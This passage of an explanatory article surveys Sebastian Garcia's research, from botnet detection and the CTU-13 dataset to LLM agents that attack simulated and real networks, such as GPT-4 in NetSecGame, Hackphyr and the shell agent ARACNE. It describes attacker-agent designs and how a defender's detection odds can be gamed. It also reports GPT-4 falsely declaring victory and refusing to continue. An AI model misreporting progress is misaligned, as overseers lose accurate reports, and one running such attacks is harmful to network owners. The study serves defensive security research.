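# Sebastian Garcia on language-model agents as attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

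## Garcia's work before language models: detecting attacks in network traffic

Sebastian Garcia is a computer-security researcher at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where he heads the Stratosphere Laboratory. He helped create CTU-13, a widely used collection of malicious network traffic, and Slips, a free program that watches a network for attacks. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have also tested whether large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, can attack computer networks on their own. They have also used LLMs to build decoys for intruders. Most of this work has several authors, and Garcia is often not the first.

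Garcia's experiments with LLMs grew out of his earlier, narrower research on whether someone can tell from network traffic alone which machines an attacker controls.

### From Argentina to Prague

Garcia started on that question in Argentina, at the National University of the Center of Buenos Aires (UNICEN), where he studied botnets. In *Network-based botnet detection*, Bilge defines a botnet as a group of infected machines controlled by a single malicious party, who may use them to send spam, host scam pages or flood a website until it stops working. Each infected machine, or bot, receives commands from a command-and-control server. Many detectors depended on the protocol of a particular botnet, so an attacker could evade them by changing it. In *Botnet Behavior Detection using Network Synchronism*, García, Zunino and Campo (2010) looked instead for bots acting at the same time, which is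 harder for an attacker to change. Bots under the same control tend to do this whatever protocol carries their commands.

Garcia continued to study behavior in his UNICEN doctoral thesis, *Identifying, Modeling and Detecting Botnet Behaviors in the Network* (2014). By then he was also working at CTU. In a talk that October, *Botnets Behavioral Patterns in the Network* (2014), he compared taking a malware file apart, which shows what the program can do, including things it never does, with studying its traffic, which shows what it does and how that changes when its owner updates it.

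Garcia founded the Stratosphere Laboratory in 2013 as a continuation of his doctoral work. The group wanted to write free software for journalists, activists and human-rights defenders, but had trouble funding it. In *Shoutout To NLnet Foundation, Our Continuous Supporter!*, the laboratory credits its existence to a first grant from NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology. One result was CivilSphere, which began in the laboratory in 2018 and, according to CTU's *CivilSphere project*, offers people at risk free help in detecting targeted attacks. Garcia is now an assistant professor, according to the staff page *Sebastián García* of CTU's Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC). He also holds a chair named after the antivirus company Avast and directs cybersecurity in CTU's computer science department.

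### Flows, detectors and decoys

An intrusion detection system is software that watches network traffic or computers for signs of an attack. Garcia's systems mostly work on network flows. A flow summarizes one connection, like a line on an itemized phone bill. It records the two addresses and ports, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. It leaves out what the two machines sent each other, so researchers can publish flow records without exposing users' messages.

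A honeypot is a fake computer or service that defenders set up to attract, detect and study attackers. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to one, so false alarms are rare. In 2024 Veronica Valeros and Garcia ran nine identical honeypots in nine cities for 65 days and collected 12.4 million flows, according to CTU's list of Garcia's publications. Human attackers can often recognize honeypots because the responses are too predictable, a weakness the group later tried to fix with LLMs.

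### The CTU-13 dataset

To compare detectors fairly, researchers need to run them on the same traffic and know which machines were infected. In *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, García, Grill and colleagues (2014) reviewed the public datasets and made their own because they found none that combined labeled botnet traffic, labeled normal traffic and the unknown background traffic of a real network.

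In 2011 they infected virtual machines running Windows XP and connected them directly to the university's network. They limited the bandwidth but, because they wanted real attacks, did not filter what the bots sent to the internet. They admitted that this choice was controversial. They recorded the traffic in two places. The recording on the computer that hosted the virtual machines contained only botnet traffic, and they used it for labeling. The recording at a university router contained both the bots' traffic and everyone else's, and it became the dataset.

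The team did this 13 times, with seven families of malware. The shortest of these scenarios lasted about 15 minutes and the longest almost 67 hours. Most had one infected machine, but two had three and two had ten. The bots sent spam, scanned for open ports, faked clicks on advertisements and flooded targets with traffic.

The labeling rule was simple. The researchers first marked every flow as background. They then marked as normal the flows that matched filters for machines they knew and controlled, such as routers and their own laboratory computers. Finally, they marked as botnet every flow to or from an infected address. In scenario 1 this gave 94,972 botnet flows, 392,433 normal ones and more than 10 million background flows about which nobody knew anything for certain. (The paper prints identical label counts for scenarios 11 and 12, surely a copying error, since the two captures involved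 different malware and differ greatly in size.)

García and colleagues then compared two of their own detectors, BClus and CAMNEP, with BotHunter, which another group developed. BClus groups addresses with similar flows and learns which groups resemble botnets. CAMNEP combines eight methods for detecting unusual traffic, and BotHunter looks for the typical stages of an infection. They tested the detectors on five scenarios with malware families that were not in the BClus training data.

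The researchers designed the scoring for network administrators, who want to find infected machines rather than count flows. An infected address counted as detected if a method flagged it at least once in a five-minute window. Early detections and early misses counted more, with a weight in window *N* of *e*^(−0.01*N*) + 1, which starts near 2 and falls toward 1. The final score was the F-measure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where the precision *P* is the weighted share of alarms that were correct and the recall *R* is the weighted share of infections that the method caught. For comparison, the researchers added a dummy detector that labels everything a botnet.

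| Scenario | What the bots did | BClus | CAMNEP | BotHunter | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One machine sent spam | 0.48 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One machine sent spam | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 6 | One machine scanned mail servers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 8 | One machine scanned and cracked passwords | 0.14 | 0.08 | no detections | 0.67 |
| 9 | Ten machines sent spam | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

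The dummy detector, which flags everything, scored highest every time. García and colleagues called it useless in a real network and attributed its high score to the shortage of labeled normal traffic, since background flows did not count. The formula also raised its score, because it divides hits by the number of infected addresses and false alarms by the number of normal ones. A detector that flags everything therefore has a precision of about one half and a recall of 1, which gives an F-measure of about two thirds.

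Still, the real detectors did badly. BClus caught more infections than CAMNEP in most scenarios, but in scenario 1 it wrongly flagged normal machines 40% of the time. CAMNEP raised few false alarms but missed nearly everything. In scenario 6, one of CAMNEP's eight internal methods scored 0.86 while the combined verdict scored 0.04, so averaging seems to have hidden the correct result. BotHunter beat both of the team's methods in that scenario only because its blacklist, which dated from January 2013, well after the capture, contained some of the addresses involved. Garcia (2015), in *CCDetector and BotnetDetectorComparer*, invited others to use the group's tools to check the comparison.

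CTU-13's makers wrote that the dataset needed more botnets, more varied attacks and more normal labels. FKIE-CAD's *CTU-13*, a catalog entry by a German cybersecurity group, lists only one operating system, the now outdated Windows XP, and no data from inside the infected machines. The team also did not publish the complete packets, for privacy reasons.

The laboratory has fixed some of this. In *The CTU-13 Dataset*, it tells users to replace the one-way flow records used in the 2014 paper with two-way records, which separate client from server and have more detailed labels. It also released an extended version with shortened packet recordings of all the traffic, described in *New dataset CTU-13-Extended now includes pcap files of normal traffic*. CTU-SME-11, which Štěpán Bendl made for a 2023 master's thesis under Garcia and Valeros, has newer and better-labeled normal traffic. According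 to the Stratosphere Laboratory, it covers 11 devices over seven days and has 99 million labeled flows.

Other people's work with CTU-13 also needs to be read with care. The derivative *CTU13 CSV Dataset* counts every address that did not attack as normal, so traffic that the original dataset labels as unknown background can be mistaken for harmless traffic. A 2020 study, *Cyber Attack Detection*, found that a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, detected more than 95% of the botnets in 8 of the 13 scenarios. That is a large improvement if false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate doesn't show whether they did, since even the dummy detector had a rate of 100%.

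### How Slips reaches an alert

Slips, short for Stratosphere Linux IPS, is the group's attempt to put behavioral detection into everyday use. An IPS, or intrusion prevention system, can block attacks as well as detect them. Slips first appeared in 2016, according to AIC's *Stratosphere Linux IPS*.

The documentation page *Architecture* describes how Slips gets from traffic to a decision. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, first turns packets into flows. Slips groups the flows into profiles by address and divides each profile into time windows, one hour long by default. Separate modules then examine the flows. For example, one checks addresses against blacklists, and others look for scans or contact with a control server.

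When a module finds something, it records a piece of evidence with a confidence value and one of five threat levels. An ordinary remote login counts as "info", a burst of probes across many addresses as "medium", password guessing as "high" and a malicious download as "critical". Slips adds up the evidence against an address within the window and issues an alert only when the total crosses a threshold. It then marks the window as malicious and, if the user has switched blocking on, blocks the address in the firewall. Because detection works window by window, Slips can treat a machine as clean again in the next hour.

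Scenario 6 of CTU-13 shows why this patience is worth having. Its bot contacted the control server every 33 seconds, with about 5,500 bytes per connection. One such flow could be a program checking the weather. Suppose a detector had a very good rule, one that matched every botnet flow and only 1% of all others. The scenario contains 4,927 botnet flows and about 2.15 million others, so the rule would flag some 21,500 flows that had nothing to do with the bot, and more than 80% of its alarms would be false. (This treats the background as clean, which nobody can guarantee.)

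Over an hour, the bot makes about 109 connections, which add up to only 0.6 megabytes, so a check on volume would miss them. Their even spacing stands out, since no person clicks every 33 seconds for an hour. García, Uhlíř and Rehak (2014) had already used such periodicity to characterize control channels in *Identifying and modeling botnet C&C behaviors*. Slips has a module for it that turns the timing, duration and size of successive flows into a string of symbols, which a trained model scores (Slips, *Detection modules*).

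Regular timing is still not proof, because mail programs and update checkers also run on timers. But this bot also scanned mail servers for two hours. Regular timing and a scan from the same address are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

Simpler rules in Slips follow the same logic. According to its *Flow Alerts*, Slips counts 20 failed remote logins in one window as password guessing, but not a single mistyped password. Ten failed look-ups of internet domains also produce evidence, since some malware tries long lists of invented names until one works. Waiting for evidence to build up delays detection. In *Technology in the Stratosphere IPS Project*, the laboratory concedes that its software is not strictly a prevention system, because it needs time to recognize malicious behavior and the attacker is already active during that time.

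As of August 2026, Slips combines trained models, expert rules and more than 40 feeds of known threats, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Slips*, which names Garcia and Alya Gomaa as main authors. Its developers are also rebuilding it using ideas from immunology. In the design for the new version, Slips Immune, a recognized attack pattern is enough to block a suspect at the firewall. The strongest response, cutting the suspect off from the local network, also requires an independent sign of damage, such as a change in a machine's usual behavior. The developers describe their use of immunology as "at best simplistic, and at worst completely wrong", and much of the design is still a plan.

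LLMs have a limited role in this rebuilding. According to the laboratory's *Stratosphere IPS Suite*, a module called RegexGenerator prompts an LLM to propose text patterns, one at a time, that might match malicious domains or file names, then rejects any that are too broad or match anything in a collection of harmless traffic. Another module uses the remaining patterns to recognize threats. The LLM writes candidate rules but does not judge live traffic, which seems a sensible division of labor, though the filter's quality is limited by that of the harmless traffic collection.

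### Why recorded traffic is not enough

CTU-13 is a recording, so if a detector blocks a bot in the tenth minute, the bot in the file still sends the same spam it sent in 2011. A live attacker might slow down, change address or move to another machine. This difference matters little for malware that follows a fixed routine, but a recording cannot be used to test a detector against an attacker that chooses each move after seeing the result of the last one.

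In *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), Arti Bandhana, Ondřej Lukáš, Garcia and Tomáš Kroupa argued that improving defensive tools requires calibrating them against a well-trained attacker. They built one with reinforcement learning, training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's goal was exfiltration, copying data out of a network to a machine it controlled. Every computer on the way had some chance of detecting the agent. They tried three variants of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The best variant reached the goal in 70% of its attempts, according to CTU's publication list.

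An agent of this kind has to practice in the network before it performs well. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly describes the current situation to an LLM, carries out the action the LLM picks and reports the result. It might not need to practice first, because it can draw on what the model learned from text. Both kinds of agent need a network that responds to their actions when they attack, and Garcia's group built a simulated one called NetSecGame.

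## NetSecGame and the first language-model attackers, 2023

In NetSecGame, a program attacks a simulated network one move at a time. Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues (2023) presented the game and the group's first LLM attackers in *Out of the Cage*. Garcia, the last of the paper's four authors, supervised the doctoral thesis of the first, Maria Rigaki. In the paper's subtitle, "stochastic parrots", a nickname critics gave LLMs, "win in cyber security environments". The better of the two LLMs won most of its games, but what that means for real attacks depends on the game's rules and the competition.

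### Moves, goal and score

The game begins after a break-in. The attacker already controls one computer inside an organization and a command-and-control server on the internet, and it wins by copying one particular piece of data to that server. After every move it receives an updated list of the networks it knows, the hosts (computers) it has found, the hosts it controls, the services it has found on them, such as a web server, and the data it has found. It has five actions:

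| Action | What the attacker specifies | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| ScanNetwork | A network | The hosts in that network |
| FindServices | A host | The services running on it |
| ExploitService | A host and one of its services | Control of the host |
| FindData | A host it controls | The data stored there |
| ExfiltrateData | Two hosts it controls and a piece of data | A copy of the data on the second host |

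The shortest win takes five moves, one of each kind. Most wins take longer because the attacker doesn't know where the data is, and in the 2023 experiments only two of the five servers had any.

Rigaki and colleagues wanted the attacker to know no more than a real one would, so the game never provides a list of legal moves. Each play of the game, called an episode, ends when the attacker succeeds, is detected or reaches the step limit. The game can change the addresses, the location of the data and the target between episodes. The researchers reasoned that real attackers usually attack a network only once, so a player shouldn't benefit from remembering addresses.

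The attacker loses 1 point per move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 if detected, which ends the episode. The return, the sum of all rewards in an episode, is therefore 100 − *n* for a win in *n* moves. Human testers needed 17.68 moves on average, for a return of 82.32. An attacker that uses up 60 moves without success gets −60, the same as one the defender catches on its tenth move.

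The experiments used two networks. The small scenario had five servers and one client, an ordinary user's computer. The full scenario had four more clients, which raised the number of possible states from about 2.7 × 10^14 to 2.3 × 10^22. Each extra client can be unknown, known or controlled (3 possibilities), its one service can be known or unknown (2), and each of the four pieces of data may or may not be known to be there (2^4 = 16). One client therefore multiplies the number of states by 3 × 2 × 16 = 96, and four clients multiply it by 96^4, or about 85 million. Most of these states never come up in play, but having so many is still a problem for basic Q-learning, whose table of estimates gets longer with every new state it visits.

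### The rule-based defender and its successors

The 2023 game had an optional defender, a set of rules rather than an agent. It represented a security team that sees every action in the network. It ignored an attacker that stayed below thresholds for how often it used one kind of action in total, in a row and within its last few moves. Above a threshold, a random draw decided whether the defender detected the attacker. If it did, the attacker lost, even if the detected move had reached the goal.

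Stratosphere Laboratory's *Global Defender*, a page of the game's current documentation, gives the default odds of detection. The defender looks at the attacker's last five actions, and a search for services has a 7.5% chance of being detected if it is at least the second such search among them. If an attacker makes four other moves and then searches ten hosts in a row, the first search is safe and the other nine carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.925^9, or about 50%. Stopping after three hosts lowers the risk to 14%. The 2023 experiments took their odds from a configuration file and may have used other values, but the same logic penalized attackers that searched widely before acting.

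A trainable defender was first on the list of planned additions. Version 0.1.0, announced in January 2026 in Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame*, supports defenders that are agents and can learn to monitor traffic, detect anomalies and block attackers. In the laboratory's example configuration, the defender's goal is to block all attackers, and it loses 5 points for each false positive. An April 2026 update, described in Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, fixed a bug that could reverse the sign of this penalty and reward the defender for false positives. The old rule-based defender is now off by default, and the laboratory plans to drop it.

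### Three ways to prompt an attacker

The simplest LLM agent sent the model one prompt per move. The prompt gave the model the role of a penetration tester, someone who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and explained the goal and the rules. It then listed the agent's recent actions, described the current state in words, gave one example of each action in the required format, and ended with a request for the next action.

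Rigaki and colleagues added the list of recent actions because, in early tests, some models repeated actions that had found nothing. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, and the state contains only what the attacker has found. If the agent searches a server that has no data, the state does not change, so without the list the next prompt would be identical, and the model would probably search the same server again.

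GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models in the main comparison, still often got stuck. The second agent therefore listed repeated actions separately, with a count for each, and reminded the model of its last move. It also changed the model's temperature based on how many recent actions were repeats. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word.

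The third agent followed ReAct, an existing method in which a model reasons before it acts. It called the LLM twice per move. In the first call, it sent the rules and the state and requested a list of the objects present and what the attacker could do with them. In the second, it added the model's answer, the examples and the recent actions, and requested the best action. The memory also recorded whether each action had been valid and whether it had helped. The agent counted an action as helpful if the state changed afterward, which gave the model some feedback in a game that otherwise rewards only final success.

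None of these agents learned from one episode to the next, so they depended on what the models already knew about network attacks.

### Results

The first comparison of the agents used the small scenario without a defender. Each setting had 30 episodes of at most 60 moves. The win rate is the share of episodes in which the attacker reached its goal.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
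| Single prompt | 0% | 100% (two runs cut short) |
| Single prompt, changing temperature | 26.67% | 43.33% |
| ReAct | 33.33% | 100% |

The choice of model mattered more than the design of the agent. Changing the temperature helped GPT-3.5 get out of its loops but more than halved GPT-4's win rate, perhaps because it added randomness to a model already choosing good moves. OpenAI's usage limits stopped two single-prompt GPT-4 runs shortly before the 60th move. If both count as losses, the win rate is 93%. ReAct also needed fewer moves, so the researchers used it with GPT-4 for the remaining NetSecGame experiments.

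There it competed with three simpler programs. One picked legal moves at random, another did the same but never repeated a move, and the third was a Q-learning agent that had trained for 50,000 episodes. After each action *a* in state *s*, Q-learning shifts its estimate of the action's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), toward *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many episodes, these updates raise the estimates for early moves that lead to a win.

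| Agent | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.21% | 2.99% | 19.43% | 2.18% |
| Random, no repeats | 54.76% | 16.28% | 41.32% | 9.63% |
| Q-learning | 67.41% | 77.96% | 58.74% | 71.0% |
| ReAct with GPT-4 | 100% | 83.33% | 100% | 50.0% |

GPT-4 was clearly the best attacker when there was no defender. Its average return of 77.13 in the full scenario means it needed about 23 moves. It still won 80% of the time in the small scenario with a limit of 30 moves.

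Adding a defender changed the ranking in the full scenario. GPT-4 won 15 of its 30 episodes, was caught in 13, and ran out of moves in two. Q-learning won 71% of its episodes and was caught in about a quarter. In both scenarios, Q-learning won more often with a defender than without one. Rigaki and colleagues suspect that it learned from detections not to repeat actions. This seems plausible, since an attacker loses only 1 point for a wasted move in an undefended network but 50 for being detected.

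(Some of the paper's detection rates for the small scenario look wrong. The random agent that never repeats a move won 54.76% of its episodes without a defender and 16.28% with one, yet the paper has the defender catching it in only 15.81%. That agent does not react to the defender, and the defender can hurt it only by catching it, so it cannot lose 38 percentage points that way. The win rates are consistent with the returns and are probably fine.)

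### CyberBattleSim and the human players

The authors also tested GPT-4 in the "chain" scenario of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's attack simulator. The attacker has to take over ten computers in sequence, each containing the login details for the next. With a single prompt per move, GPT-4 won all ten runs in an average of 31 moves. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, also won every run, averaging 22.3 moves after 50 training episodes. Two random agents never won within 100 moves.

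GPT-4's average return was slightly higher than the deep Q-network's, 6,160.7 against 6,154.2, but only because CyberBattleSim gives points for some unnecessary actions. In early tests, GPT-4 sometimes found every computer except the last, declared victory and refused to continue, so the researchers helped it by falsely telling it that the network had more than 20 computers. The deep Q-network had the advantage of training on the same chain it then had to solve. *DefenderBench* (2025), a collection of security tests for LLM agents, reused this chain and describes CyberBattleSim's network layout as fixed.

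The comparison with people was informal. Eight testers played the small NetSecGame scenario without a defender, in 22 sessions. They averaged 17.68 moves, close to the 16.9 implied by ReAct's return of 83.10. The 2023 text describes the testers as having "varying degrees of security background knowledge", but in the 2024 conference version Rigaki and colleagues call them "human experts", which nothing in the results supports. The testers played several times and noticed patterns, for example that a certain web server showed they had found the right part of the network, whereas GPT-4 started afresh every time. GPT-4 therefore planned about as efficiently as a few people with some practice, in a game with five kinds of move.

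### How far the wins go

GPT-4's win rates are uncertain because each comes from only 30 episodes. In the defended full scenario, GPT-4 won 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%, entirely below Q-learning's 71%. In the defended small scenario, it won 25, which gives an interval of roughly 66% to 93%. That range includes Q-learning's 78%, so GPT-4's apparent lead there may be chance. Its perfect scores without a defender are much more certain, since 30 wins in 30 put the true rate at about 89% or more.

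The agents did not compete on equal terms, and each had some advantages. No prompt told GPT-4 to avoid detection, or even that a defender might be present. It sometimes searched all the hosts for services before attacking any of them, which is sensible without a defender but is the behavior this defender punishes. Q-learning had 50,000 episodes to learn this. GPT-4's 50% win rate is therefore that of an attacker that wasn't trying to hide, and a sentence or two about the defender in the prompt might have raised it.

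The Q-learning agent played with fixed IP addresses because its table lists specific addresses and is useless once they change. GPT-4 faced new addresses in every episode and read them from the prompt, which is an advantage for an attacker entering an unfamiliar network. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) later isolated the problem of changing addresses by keeping everything else the same.

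GPT-4 was also given most of a winning strategy. The single-prompt agent's instructions told it to exploit the services it knew, look for data on every host it controlled and send whatever it found to the target, and they warned it several times not to repeat itself. Avoiding repetition helps an attacker a lot on its own, since the random agent that never repeated a move won more than half of its games in the small scenario.

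The game differs most from a real attack in how exploits work. In NetSecGame an attacker names a host and a service, and the exploit succeeds with a probability set in advance, which was 100% in these experiments. A real attacker has to find a weakness in a particular version of the software, get the attack code to run and deal with confusing errors when it doesn't. The experiments showed that GPT-4 could put the steps of an attack in a sensible order, but they did not test whether an LLM can carry out those steps. In her thesis, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) likewise assumes that the attacker is already inside the network and confines the network attacks to simulators.

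A simulated attack compromises no real systems, and a simulation is fast enough for an agent to play 50,000 episodes, which would be very slow on real machines. The 2023 paper proposed moving to virtual machines with real attack tools as a later step.

### A second paper and newer models

Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues extended the study in *Prompt. Exploit. Repeat* (2024). They again report a 100% win rate without a defender, and up to 53.3% in the hardest defended scenario, which is 16 wins instead of 15 if they still ran 30 episodes. They also write that the LLM agents outperformed conventional reinforcement learning, and Stratosphere Laboratory repeats this claim in *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*. The claim fits the earlier results without a defender, but it could hold with a defender only if Q-learning did far worse than its earlier 71%. A better argument for LLMs, which both texts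 also make, is that they can attack a new network without retraining.

Rigaki and colleagues reported several practical problems in 2023. GPT-3.5 and the open models they tried proposed scanning addresses that did not appear in the current state, or exfiltrating data that did not exist. A typo or a change in word order could alter a model's choices. GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5, and OpenAI kept updating its models, so other researchers might not be able to reproduce the results. To avoid the problems of cost and reproducibility, the team planned to train an open model for the task, which Rigaki, Catania and Garcia did in *Hackphyr* (2024).

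Both GPT models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest. Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, survey later research on automated penetration testing, up to early 2026. Some of the newer work covers the part NetSecGame leaves out. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) had agents attack software flaws without first describing the flaws to them.

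## Smaller models, real command lines and unfamiliar networks, 2024 to 2026

The GPT-4 agent sent OpenAI a description of the network before every move. That is harmless in a simulation, but a company testing its own defenses would be giving an outside firm a map of its weak points. Rigaki and colleagues built Hackphyr, an attacker that runs on a single graphics card, partly for this reason. A local model also has no usage fees, works without an internet connection, and changes only when its owner changes it. (Criminals would benefit too, since no provider could see their requests or close their account.)

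### How a small model learned the game

Hackphyr began as Zephyr-7b-β, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Rigaki and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 has at least 100 times as many. They chose Zephyr because it could already follow instructions, produced correctly formatted output and contained some knowledge of networks. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of one task.

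They used QLoRA to fit this onto one card with 32 GB of memory. QLoRA compresses the original weights, keeps them fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction is a multiple of *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*. The team chose *r* = 4 after trying 16 combinations of settings. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while its correction has 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 32,768.

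The team trained Hackphyr, which can run without a commercial model, on about 1,640 questions with answers. About 1,080 tested whether the model understood the rules and the state of the game, 450 asked for legal moves, and 113 asked for the best next move. Three commercial models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude, wrote most of the questions and answers, and people then corrected them. The 113 best moves came from GPT-4's own games in the small scenario, and the team kept only moves that had revealed something new.

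The checking missed at least one error. In an example printed in the paper, the question is about which services the attacker can exploit, but the answer lists scans of networks that don't appear in the question.

To see which training data mattered, Rigaki and colleagues left out each part in turn and had the resulting models play 150 episodes of the full scenario without a defender. The smallest part was the 113 best moves, about 7% of the data. The model trained without them never won, although it made fewer invalid moves than the original Zephyr (18% instead of 44%). The model trained without the 450 questions about legal moves still won 85% of the time, close to the complete Hackphyr's 89%.

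### Hackphyr's results

The team added a harder scenario with three networks. The attacker starts in the clients' network and must get data from a server network that it can reach only by taking over a machine in another server network. This takes at least eight moves instead of five. Hackphyr's training examples of good moves came only from the small scenario, so the other two tested whether it could apply what it had learned to different scenarios. Each cell below gives the win rate without a defender, then with one, for episodes of up to 100 moves.

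| Agent | Small | Full | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41% / 4% | 31% / 3% | 5% / 0.1% |
| Q-learning | 67% / 78% | 59% / 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Original Zephyr | 30% / 3% | 24% / 3% | 2% / 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% / 20% | 30% / 17% | 10% / 7% |
| Hackphyr | 94% / 60% | 89% / 44% | 50% / 23% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 83% | 100% / 53% | 82% / 36% |

Fine-tuning clearly improved Zephyr's play. The original model did worse than an agent making random moves, though that agent had the advantage of choosing only from legal moves. The fine-tuned version, Hackphyr, beat GPT-3.5 in every scenario and won half its games in a type of network that was not in its training data.

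Hackphyr compares less favorably with Q-learning than the summaries suggest. In the journal version, *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2025) write that Hackphyr "outperformed all baseline agents". In the 2024 results, this is true without a defender and in the three-network scenario. With a defender, however, Q-learning beat Hackphyr by 18 percentage points in the small scenario and 27 in the full one. As in 2023, the LLMs' prompts did not mention avoiding detection.

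GPT-4's lead in the three-network scenario is also uncertain. Rigaki and colleagues describe 150 episodes per model, but no whole number of wins out of 150 gives GPT-4's win rates of 82.35% and 36.36%. Those rates would fit 14 wins in 17 episodes and 4 in 11. If GPT-4 played that few episodes, its lead over Hackphyr when a defender is present could easily be due to chance.

### Where Hackphyr went wrong

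Rigaki and colleagues counted how often each type of move followed another. GPT-4 always began by scanning a network, searched for services after 93% of its scans, and looked for data after 99% of its exploits. Hackphyr followed the same general order less consistently, and it usually scanned every network before looking for services.

It was most likely to make an invalid move at the start of an episode. The team suspected this was because the opening state was harder to interpret and it had no list of recent moves to go on. Errors also came in runs, with a 55% chance that an invalid move would be followed by another. The original Zephyr had no workable routine, and its next move was invalid between a quarter and half of the time, whatever it had just done.

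In the games it lost, Hackphyr often searched for services repeatedly without moving on to an exploit. Stratosphere Laboratory's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025) likens this to "decision inertia", a human tendency to stick with a safe, familiar action. The loops may not need a psychological explanation, since a nearly unchanged prompt could account for them, as it could for those of 2023. Rigaki writes in her thesis that the training data addressed repetition, but it evidently didn't eliminate the problem. The laboratory now suggests giving the agent a better memory.

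Hackphyr still only picked moves in a simulation. In *Let It Hack* (2026), locally run open Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters carried out several real exploits on a standard test system without human help.

### ARACNE at the command line

ARACNE, from February 2025, attacks by entering Linux commands, whereas agents in NetSecGame choose from five moves. It logs in to a computer over SSH, a protocol for remote login, using a username and password supplied by its operator. As in NetSecGame, the attack therefore begins after the break-in.

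Tomas Nieponice built ARACNE during a three-week internship at the Stratosphere Laboratory, where Garcia and Veronica Valeros supervised him. Nieponice (2025), in *Introducing ARACNE, a new LLM-based shell pentesting agent*, wrote that the group was not releasing the code, for ethical and security reasons.

In *ARACNE*, Nieponice, Valeros and Garcia (2025) split the work between models. The planner, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the goal and the history so far. It writes a list of steps and a way to check for success, and judges whether the agent has reached the goal. The interpreter, Meta's Llama 3.1, turns the first step into a single command. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the history, and the planner then revises its plan. For example, to find a password in a hidden file, the planner might start with a step to list all files, then revise the plan to open the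 hidden file that the listing reveals.

This division keeps the more capable model for the harder job. Even that model was fairly cheap, at $1.10 per million input tokens (pieces of words), compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1.

The third model, GPT-4o, is an optional summarizer. Some commands produce pages of output, which soon fill the planner's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Summarizing the output allows longer attacks but loses detail.

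The first target was shelLM, the group's own decoy, in which another LLM imitates a Linux computer. Nieponice and colleagues set ten goals, such as finding hidden files or moving to another computer, and tried each once with the summarizer and once without. Experts checked the outcomes by hand. ARACNE reached six goals in each setting, four of them the same. Its successful attempts averaged 2.8 commands without the summarizer and 11.2 with it. The researchers state that no attack succeeded after more than 20 commands, but their results include a success after 29.

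Each goal was attempted only once in each setting, so these differences may be due to chance. ARACNE also failed to gain higher privileges in both settings, stopping after a single command, which suggests that the planner wrongly concluded it had succeeded. shelLM invents its files and neighboring computers as it goes, so a success there may exist only in the text of the conversation.

The second target, Bandit, was a better test. It is a set of 33 exercises on the OverTheWire website that teach Linux commands on a real system. ARACNE had up to ten attempts at each exercise, with 20 commands per attempt, and did not use the summarizer. It solved 19 exercises (57.58%), 13 at the first attempt and six after retries. It used about four commands on average, though that average seems to cover only the successful attempts.

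Nieponice and colleagues present this as a 0.48% improvement on HackSynth, an earlier agent by other researchers that scored 57.1%. Each exercise is worth three percentage points, so this is a tie at best. A single run through 33 exercises cannot produce a score of 57.1%, so HackSynth was probably tested on a different set.

ARACNE left 14 Bandit exercises unsolved, at least seven of them because of gaps in the connecting software rather than in the models' reasoning. It could log in only with a password, which ruled out three exercises that require a cryptographic key, and it could not answer yes-or-no questions from a running program, which ruled out another four. Such gaps are fairly easy to fix. On the other hand, people have published many solutions to Bandit, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

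### One network, six sets of addresses

ARACNE's models had no training on their targets. If an agent does train on a network, the network may change before the agent attacks. Companies routinely change their machines' IP addresses, which is enough to defeat an agent like the Q-learning one of 2023. In March 2026 Ondřej Lukáš, Garcia and seven colleagues in Prague, El Paso and Mendoza studied this problem in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*. They made six versions of one NetSecGame network that differed only in their IP addresses. The agents that needed training trained on five versions, and the researchers tested every agent on the sixth, with up to 100 moves per episode and no defender.

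The network had 11 hosts, 4 subnetworks, 13 services and 5 pieces of data. In this version of the game, an attacker also names the host it acts from, so the possible actions are:

- 11 × 4 = 44 network scans
- 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 searches of one host from another, half for services and half for data
- 11 × 13 = 143 exploits
- 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 ways to copy a piece of data between hosts.

That makes 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1,034 actions. Only a fraction are legal at a time, but nearly all of the 1,034 include an address that changes when the network is renumbered. An agent that identifies actions by address therefore faces an almost entirely new set of actions, although the winning strategy is the same.

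| Agent | Win rate on networks used in training | Win rate on the new network |
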